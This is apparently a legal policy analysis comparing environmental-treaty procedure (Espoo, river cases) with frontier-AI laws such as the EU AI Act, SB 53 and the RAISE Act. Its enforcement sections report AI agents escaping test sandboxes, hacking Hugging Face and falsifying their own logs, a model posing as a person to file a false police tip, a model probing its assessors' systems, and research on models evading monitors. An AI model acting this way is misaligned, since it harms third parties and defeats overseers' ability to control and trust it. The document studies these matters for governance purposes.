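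Ukraine built the Bystroe canal to take ships through the Danube delta, beside Romania, without first notifying or consulting its neighbours. While the Espoo bodies considered Romania's complaint, Ukraine built dams at the sea entrance and opened the canal to ships, according to the Ukrainian environmental group EPL. The record of the 2008 meeting, published by UNECE, includes the committee's findings against Ukraine. Mediafax reported in *Espoo Convention* that the parties also warned Ukraine not to continue the works.

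The committee was still following up the case in 2023 (UNECE, 2023). *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* compares it with the Gabčíkovo dam case and notes that the proceedings in both disputes were still pending or substantially unsettled. In December 2023, Ukraine's environment minister announced that the canal dispute was over, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Minister*. Belousova's *Ukraine and Romania settle environmental dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal* reports that he linked the result to Ukraine's integration with the EU and that a joint commission with Romania would follow.

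Ukraine met the treaty's requirements about 15 years after the finding of a breach, and kept the canal. The committee's persistence may have helped, but Ukraine had become a candidate for EU membership in 2022 and needed Romania's support in the war with Russia.

Lithuania complained in 2011 about Belarus's Ostrovets plant, which is about 50 km from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Belarus had been building for months when the parties first found a breach. In 2019 they found that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of site, but by then, as with the mill at Fray Bentos, moving the plant was no longer realistic.

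Hinkley Point C is especially relevant to AI because the dispute concerned an unlikely disaster. Britain did not notify other countries because it considered a severe accident too improbable. An Irish conservation group, An Taisce, challenged this in the English courts and lost in 2014. But the Espoo committee held that Britain should have notified states where it could not rule out significant harm from an accident. Britain then asked other countries whether they still wanted to be consulted, and several did. The committee suggested that Britain consider pausing the work in the meantime, but the work continued.

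None of the three projects stopped, and the Espoo process is not known to have changed the design or site of any of them. All three states later took some of the steps they had missed. But these are unusually bitter disputes. If a government notifies its neighbours on time and moves a factory after they object, nobody complains to the committee, so the committee's cases understate what the treaty achieves.

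### Whether assessments change decisions

Studies of domestic environmental impact assessments cover projects that are more ordinary. In *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, Wood and Jones (1997) examined 40 British planning decisions, mostly by interviewing people involved in them. They concluded that assessment had influenced decisions gradually rather than revolutionising them.

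A second British study, *Impact Mitigation in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Tinker, Cobb and colleagues, 2005), compared the protective measures that developers proposed in their environmental statements with the binding conditions attached to their permits in 40 cases in the east of England. About half of the proposed measures never became binding, but the authorities added many others that the developers had not proposed.

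Ruple and Capone's *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (2016) found a clearer effect in the United States. It compared oil and gas projects in the western mountain states as companies first proposed them with the versions federal agencies approved after a full study. The approved versions did significantly less environmental damage.

None of these studies can establish what would have happened without an assessment. Most large projects that could serve as a comparison were also assessed. Researchers could compare projects just above and just below the size that triggers an assessment, but developers can shrink or split a project to stay below it. The people interviewed may not know what changed an official's mind.

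Comparing the first proposal with the final approval can misstate an assessment's effect. A company may ask for 100 wells when it expects to get 70, which makes the assessment look more effective than it was. Or it may move the wells away from a river before applying because it knows an assessment is coming, an effect of the duty that the comparison would miss.

The evidence therefore suggests that assessments more often modify projects than stop them, but it does not reliably show how large the effect is. It also comes from countries where opponents can usually challenge a permit in court. A duty that leads only to a declaration may have less influence, since the developer risks less by doing the assessment badly or skipping it.

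### Two theories of compliance

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally intend to keep the treaties they join. When they fail, it is often because the text is unclear, they lack money or expertise, or change takes time. The paper therefore recommends sharing information, discussing the problem and helping the state comply, rather than imposing sanctions, which are costly and seldom used. Espoo's committee follows this approach, as do many other environmental treaties. *Chasing Hamlet's Ghost* (Omura, 2010) describes the approach as a "help desk" and warns that states can use a lack of assistance as an excuse.

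In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) did not dispute that states usually comply, but replied that a treaty may have high compliance because it requires little that its members would not have done anyway. They defined the "depth" of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement.

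Suppose notifying a neighbour costs a government $1 million, and a public finding of breach would cost it $5 million in lost goodwill. The government will notify, but if the duty also required it to delay a project at a cost of $500 million, the same loss of goodwill would not be enough to make it comply. A perfect record of notification would therefore not show whether the government would accept the delay.

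The cases mostly fit this second theory. Uruguay accepted monitoring, which required little of it, but raised the mill's output without Argentina's agreement. Britain sent letters about Hinkley Point C but did not pause construction. Ukraine ignored a warning to stop, and complied fully only once it had much more to gain from good relations with Romania and the EU.

Chayes and Chayes can still explain part of the record. Britain made its mistake over an unclear rule about improbable accidents, and it consulted once the committee clarified the rule. Monitoring also led to the screens at Fray Bentos without any threat. Information and dialogue seem to work where the state has no strong reason to resist. A government that believes it is in a race to develop frontier AI would have a strong reason to resist a delay.

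### Countermeasures after a declaration

If persuasion fails, an injured state has one remedy that needs no court: countermeasures. It may temporarily stop performing one of its own duties towards the state at fault to make that state comply. For example, if A fails to give B an assessment it owes, B might suspend its duty under a research treaty to share data with A. This would normally be a breach, but A's earlier breach justifies it.

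Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility limit the countermeasures an injured state may take against a state that has breached its obligations. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or use countermeasures as punishment. As far as possible, it must choose measures that it can reverse, and it must end them when the other state complies.

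Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. In a 1978 arbitration over air routes, the tribunal accepted an American plan to suspend some French flights after France had obstructed an American airline. In the Gabčíkovo case, the ICJ found that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned their joint project. B has suffered no material loss, so a court would probably accept only modest measures from it.

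A court's declaration that state A broke its duty to assess makes countermeasures safer for state B. A state that takes countermeasures based on its own view of the law commits a breach itself if that view turns out to be wrong. The declaration removes that risk for B, though B's countermeasures could still be disproportionate.

But B also needs A to have an outstanding obligation. After the 2010 judgment, Argentina had no lawful basis for countermeasures over the missed consultation, because the Court had held that the breach was over and that the declaration repaired it. If the court instead held, in line with the 2025 climate opinion, that A must still carry out the assessment, B could suspend the data sharing until A did so. B should therefore ask the court to state expressly that the duty continues, even if the court will not order A to perform it.

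A treaty can rule out countermeasures. Omura concludes that the compliance procedures of most environmental treaties will usually do so, except perhaps against persistent and egregious breaches. States that set up a similar compliance committee for AI would need to say whether an injured state could still take countermeasures when the committee failed.

B can also respond without breaking any of its duties, and then it needs no justification. Lithuania stopped buying electricity from Belarus when the first Ostrovets reactor began supplying the grid in November 2020. Belarus lost a customer but kept the reactor running and connected the second one in 2023.

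## Procedural duties on AI developers and what breaches have cost

Governments have so far placed duties to assess and report AI risks mainly on companies. The ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved consent, but a regulator can fine a company without its consent, so these duties may be easier to enforce than the ones Uruguay and Costa Rica broke. The table covers three laws and the promises that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

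| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Main steps | Notify the Commission of the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report at release, report critical incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds |
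| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | None |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Must the enforcer prove harm? | No, but some incident reports are due only after harm | No, but most incident reports are due only after harm | As in California | Not applicable |
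| Can it stop a release? | Yes, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No | No | Only if the company keeps its promise |

### The EU's power to recall a model

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They may therefore have to notify it before training is finished, whereas a Californian developer need not publish anything about a particular model until its release.

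Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. A signatory sends the Commission a report on each model before release, and releases the model only if the company itself judges the risks acceptable. That condition on release is a substantive limit, although the company sets its own criteria.

Until August 2026, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026). It can now demand information, test models and require a developer to reduce a risk. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also fine developers that ignore a request for information or give misleading answers. The Commission must show intent or negligence, but it does not have to show damage. Nor does it need a prior court judgment, as the EU did before it could fine Ireland over the Derrybrien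 wind farm.

In serious cases the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer that refuses can be fined. This rule goes beyond procedure more clearly than any other in the table, because the Commission can use it when its own evaluation finds a serious risk, even if the developer has filed every document. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, so the law imposes no standstill.

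The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a fine under these powers. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, including the duties for high-risk AI systems, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

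### Self-written rules in California and New York

SB 53 applies most fully to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

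The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It breaks the law if it makes a false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

In California, each company writes its own framework, and the law does not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger, it breaks the law by releasing one and can be punished. But it can also change the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

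The $1 million penalty is small for the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in less than 20 minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $900 million. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The amendments that lowered the maximum also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

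New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Developers will have to report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, the law firm Davis Polk notes. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also lets a regulator write more detailed rules, while California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

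New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. This resembles a standstill, but the statement mainly covers contact details and ownership, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

California and New York both considered a substantive limit before adopting procedural duties. Bills in both states would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed his state's bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor's amendments removed it.

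Without audits, the state may not notice a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois has since become the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, but want California to strengthen its assessment system and obtain enough information about serious incidents.

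The US government does not require any of this. A June 2026 executive order asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

### Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

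In Seoul, companies promised more than California or New York requires. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments. No regulator enforces the promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned similar promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

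Two signatories of the Seoul commitments soon faced complaints about openness. One was Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

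Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the company. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company published a report in August, about six weeks after the release.

Neither company paid a penalty. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so whether they broke a promise is open to dispute. The newer laws did not yet apply, because the EU's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025 and California's in January 2026.

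A similar delay today would probably violate SB 53, which requires the report before or at release. Calling the release experimental might not help, because the law exempts a model shared primarily so that others can develop or evaluate it, which hardly describes a chatbot open to the public. California could seek a penalty without showing that anyone had used the model to cause harm.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

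The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the framework required extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

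OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and its tests suggested this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and admitted it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

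The Midas Project's founder called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public record of a penalty over the release.

The complaint did not depend on proof that the model had helped a hacker, because releasing it without the promised safeguards would be a breach. That is a strength of this kind of duty. Its weakness is that OpenAI had written the rule and was defending its own reading of it. Uruguay had similar freedom to decide what its environmental assessments contained. A company that expects penalties for breaking its framework also has a reason to make vaguer promises.

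### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest enforcement action so far followed an incident that did cause harm. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

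California's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories of critical incident require death, injury or other harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

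The fourth category arguably applied, because outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But KQED reads the exclusion as covering the test. Even without the exclusion, OpenAI could argue that accessing five datasets did not show a greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. No court has decided the question, and OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway.

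The EU's code of practice is broader because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, with no minimum number of injuries. OpenAI has signed it, but these reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the company sent one. California's incident reports are also confidential. At a hearing in August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

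State officials then turned to older laws. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy law. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. It sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

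The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that protects rights shared by a community. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

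OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December, the case was only weeks old and the allegations were unproven.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $132,500. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message in consumer cases as a separate violation, which could make the total much larger. But an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to the company than any of these penalties, and SB 53's published duties do not give the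 state an equally direct way to obtain such an order.

### A false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

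In one case on 18 July, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, posing as a person who might have information. The tip was marked as spam.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Counted to 7 October, the delay was 81 days.

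None of the AI laws discussed here appears to have required a report. The tip did not lead to any deaths or injuries. The category for deceptive models in California's SB 53 covers deception of the developer, but this model deceived the police. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model under SB 53. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires much more serious consequences. New York's law had not taken effect, and its criteria are the same as California's.

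There is no public record of a sanction either. Laws against false police reports generally require someone to know that the report is false, which would be hard to show here if no employee knew about the tip. Anthropic lost some public trust and restricted its own testing. The police had no right to hear from Anthropic, and the 15-day deadline in SB 53 would not have shortened the delay, because it runs from the discovery of a critical incident and this was not one.

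### What the US-China channel requires

State B is in a similar position, because these laws do not require a developer in A to warn B. A warning would have to come from A's government, and arrangements between states for giving such warnings about AI are new.

In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In September, after a summit, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. No published text requires either country to use the channel, specifies which incidents it covers, or sets a deadline for warnings.

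An informal document can still be legally binding. In 1994 the ICJ held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement, because they listed commitments the two states had accepted. As far as is publicly known, the September announcement contains no comparable commitment. Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after those talks included the agreement.

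The rules for nuclear accidents are much clearer. Under a 1986 convention that both countries have joined, a state must promptly notify others of an accident that could spread harmful radiation to them. A similar duty for AI would help B respond to an attack, but notice after an incident would come too late to affect the decision to train or release the model.

The AI channel could still be useful. Officials who already know whom to call may share a warning because it suits both governments. But if China learned of a dangerous American model only from the news, it could not rely on the September announcement to claim that the United States had broken a duty to notify it.

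### Why a fine in A gives B no remedy

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters investigation that Mission Local describes. If a US authority fined OpenAI over this, the money would go to public funds in the United States, and Germany would receive nothing.

Germany would have no claim to the fine because OpenAI owes its duties under American law to American authorities. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that the acts of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state, so a claim against the United States would have to be that the country itself failed to take due care. The website's owner could sue OpenAI under ordinary civil law for the owner's losses, but that claim would belong to the owner, not Germany.

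If A fined its developer $1 million for failing to publish an assessment, B would still have no assessment, no notice and no talks. A could cite the fine as evidence of due care. A could also owe B a warning about an incident that A's own law did not require the developer to report.

B might not even learn what A knows. SB 53 allows California officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. That could show B a general trend, but would do little to help it protect its hospitals from a particular model.

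B can pass its own law instead. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. B could demand an assessment from A's company, and fine the company or exclude its model if it refused. B would not have to prove that A broke international law, but this works only if the company values B's market. It would also do little about a model still in testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a model OpenAI had not yet released, so a foreign regulator could not have taken that model off the market.

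## The argument that procedure alone cannot restrain AI

Where B cannot fine A's company itself, it has to rely on A's own duties to assess the model and consult. The case for doubting that such duties could hold back a government determined to have frontier AI has four premises:

1. If nobody can prove harm, a court will grant only a declaration.
2. Nobody can prove the gravest AI harms before they happen, and afterwards they may be beyond repair.
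3. A declaration costs a competing state less than delay.
4. A state that completes the procedure may go ahead whatever the assessment reveals.

The argument's conclusion is that only substantive limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs, can restrain AI development. The premise about proof mostly concerns the technology, while the other three premises concern law and politics, which states can change by treaty.

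### A declaration as the only remedy

The river cases support this premise. Even Uruguay was not ordered to stop or pay, though it broke the same duties over two mills in a row.

The premise is too broad, though. Courts applying EU and US law can cancel a permit over a missing study, and the Basel Convention requires a state to take back waste that it exported without notice. Even under customary law, the 2025 climate opinion suggests that a court could order A to make the assessment it skipped. It would be more accurate to say that, without a special treaty or proof of harm, B would probably get a declaration and perhaps a late assessment. The argument can still hold with that correction, since neither remedy by itself stops A's company from using the model.

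### Harm that nobody can prove in time

Argentina and Nicaragua failed to prove harm, but they could at least take samples from a river. Evidence about a frontier model comes mainly from testing it and watching it work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied how long people will be able to gather such evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. B would need audits to learn of the risk, monitoring to notice a new danger and investigations to prove what caused an attack.

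AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

Monitors commonly check an AI agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. The institute's tests found problems with both, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing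 it down may also be able to plan something harmful without leaving a written trace.

In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

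The 45 per cent figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of all its runs. The researchers also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complex steps. The results show what models can do when told to, not how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI still finds monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

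Research at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic training improves. Later training by trial and error can also make them better at controlling what they write. The measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

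Models can also distort the assessment, because they sometimes cheat in tests of their abilities. AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. It did no damage, but an assessor who misses such cheating could badly misjudge a model. AISI warns that its count of these attempts is probably too low.

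A separate difficulty is that money cannot repair some harms. Nicaragua could pay for felled trees, but no payment would undo a pandemic that criminals had started with a model's help. If people permanently lost control of AI, courts might no longer exist to hear the claim.

All this supports the premise, but B only has to prove risk, not harm, to show that A should have assessed the model. In the road case, the ICJ inferred the risk from the project's size and surroundings. A court could similarly look at how much computing power the training used and what the company's previous model could do.

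Smaller harms are also easier to prove, and can serve as warnings. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several from 2026 besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. After these incidents, A could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the danger. But outside researchers discovered the RubyGems attack only months later, and a company can release another model in that time.

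The difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous also weakens some of the alternatives to procedure, because a ban on dangerous models can't be applied if nobody can tell which models are dangerous. This is a reason to limit something that outsiders can measure, such as the computing power used in training.

### Whether a declaration costs less than delay

A state that weighs only costs and benefits will skip the procedure if

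G > p × C

G is what the state gains by skipping the procedure, mainly the value of avoiding delay. p is the chance that others notice the omission and show that it was a breach. C is the total harm to the state from being caught, including lost goodwill, any court order and any retaliation.

Competition makes G large. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty to prevent its premature development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents the draft, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Article 8 of the Prevention Articles gives a neighbour up to six months to reply to a notification. The United States could lose its whole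 lead if it waited that long and China did not.

The figures in the table, in billions of dollars, are invented to illustrate the inequality. They assume that A loses $1 billion for each month of delay, that the procedure takes six months, and that a declaration costs it $1 billion in goodwill.

| What A faces if caught | G | p | C | p × C | Does skipping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration | 6 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
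| A declaration and a six-month suspension of the model | 6 | 50% | 7 | 3.5 | Yes |
| The same, plus trade restrictions on chips that cost A $20 billion | 6 | 50% | 27 | 13.5 | No |
| A declaration, where the procedure runs alongside training and delays A by only a week | 0.25 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | No |

At these odds, a declaration would have to cost A more than $12 billion to deter it. A suspension as long as the delay A avoided would still be too weak, because A would suffer it only if caught. Such a suspension would deter A only if the chance of being caught were above about 86 per cent.

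A declaration is enough in the last row because the procedure burdens A so little. States could achieve the same result by letting companies train while the governments talk, but they would then give up any control over the training itself.

The calculation omits some reasons for A to comply. The assessment has some value to A because A's own hospitals are also at risk, so G should be reduced by that amount. A may also want its rival to keep assessing. If A's breach leads the rival to abandon its own assessments, and A values those at $15 billion, then C rises from $1 billion to $16 billion and p × C rises to $8 billion. A would then no longer gain by skipping the assessment, even without a court order or trade restrictions. Two competing states might therefore both follow a procedure that neither would follow alone.

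That depends on each state noticing what the other does and caring about the future. A government that expects the next model to give it a decisive military or economic lead may put G so high that no realistic penalty would exceed it. Nobody knows the figures for any government, so we can use the inequality to see which changes would help, but not to predict what A will do.

### Proceeding after a bad assessment

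Suppose A does assess the model, and its experts report a 2 per cent chance that criminals will use it to start a pandemic. A tells B, listens to its objections and approves the training unchanged. A has then performed its procedural duties, and B cannot veto the training.

A has probably still broken the duty of prevention, because under the climate opinion a state may not disregard plausible risks, and A disregarded a finding by its own experts. A state's own assessment can therefore be used as evidence against it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that people who go ahead with designing an AI system despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility.

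The case is harder if A responds with some safeguards. If these cut the estimate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a court would have to decide whether 1 per cent was acceptable, and the law provides no figure. Article 10 of the Prevention Articles lists factors for the two states to weigh, including the degree of risk, the importance of the activity and the means of repairing any harm. The lack of any means of repair would count against A, but A could reply that AI brings enormous economic and medical benefits. A could also argue, under Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility, that it breaches a duty to prevent harm only if harm occurs.

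A might also avoid receiving a bad assessment. Since each state decides what its assessments contain, A could choose a friendly assessor or leave out the risk of misuse by criminals. B could argue that the assessment was careless, but would have to prove it.

The premise therefore holds for procedural duties but not for the law as a whole, because the duty of prevention continues after the procedure ends. The duty that restrains A at that point is substantive, which partly supports the argument's conclusion.

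### Whether substantive limits avoid these problems

A fixed cap on training would remove some of the difficulties. B would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, and A could not comply by studying the danger and then going ahead.

But A would have more to gain by breaking a cap. Skipping a six-month procedure gains it six months, whereas breaking a cap may get it a model that no other state is allowed to build. If such a model is worth $100 billion to A, and A again has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to deter it. The reasoning that makes a declaration look weak therefore also implies that a cap needs much stronger enforcement than a procedure does.

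Other states also have to find out whether A is obeying the cap. The institute's draft would have governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues doubt that rivals would trust voluntary reports. Reporting and admitting inspectors are procedural duties, and without them other states could not tell whether A had kept to the cap.

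Inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal military or commercial secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a trade-off between security and transparency. It proposes that states design their AI agents to refuse instructions that would break a particular treaty. This could make some commitments self-enforcing, but other states would still need a way to check that the agents worked as promised.

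The existing substantive duty, the duty of prevention, does not set a fixed limit either. It requires due care, and what counts as due care depends on what A knows or should know about the risk. A learns that largely by assessing the model and talking to the states it might harm.

Procedure can also lead to limits later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate on research into the ozone layer and to exchange information, without capping any chemical. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which capped ozone-depleting chemicals. The same approach has achieved less on climate change. Governments have had reporting duties under a 1992 convention for three decades, and global emissions have risen over that time. One difference is that only a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Likewise, only a few companies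 build frontier models, but the economic stakes are closer to those of fossil fuels, and nobody has a substitute for a more capable model.

Even if an assessment leads to no limits, it records what A knew and when. That record would help B challenge A's choice of safeguards if criminals later attacked B's hospitals.

### The dispute over proceduralised law

Lawyers have argued for years, outside the context of AI, about international law's turn to procedure, which some call proceduralisation. Brunnée cites Martti Koskenniemi and Jan Klabbers in connection with it. In *The Fate of International Law* (2007), Koskenniemi criticised what he called deformalisation, in which law is reduced to procedures and broad directives, and experts and officials decide the substance. He worried that such law presents political choices as technical ones, and so lets the institutions that dominate a field follow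 their own preferences.

Much of this criticism fits AI. Whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research is a political choice. In California, AI companies make much of that choice when they write their own safety frameworks. An agreed procedure can also let governments appear active while they put off deciding what to forbid.

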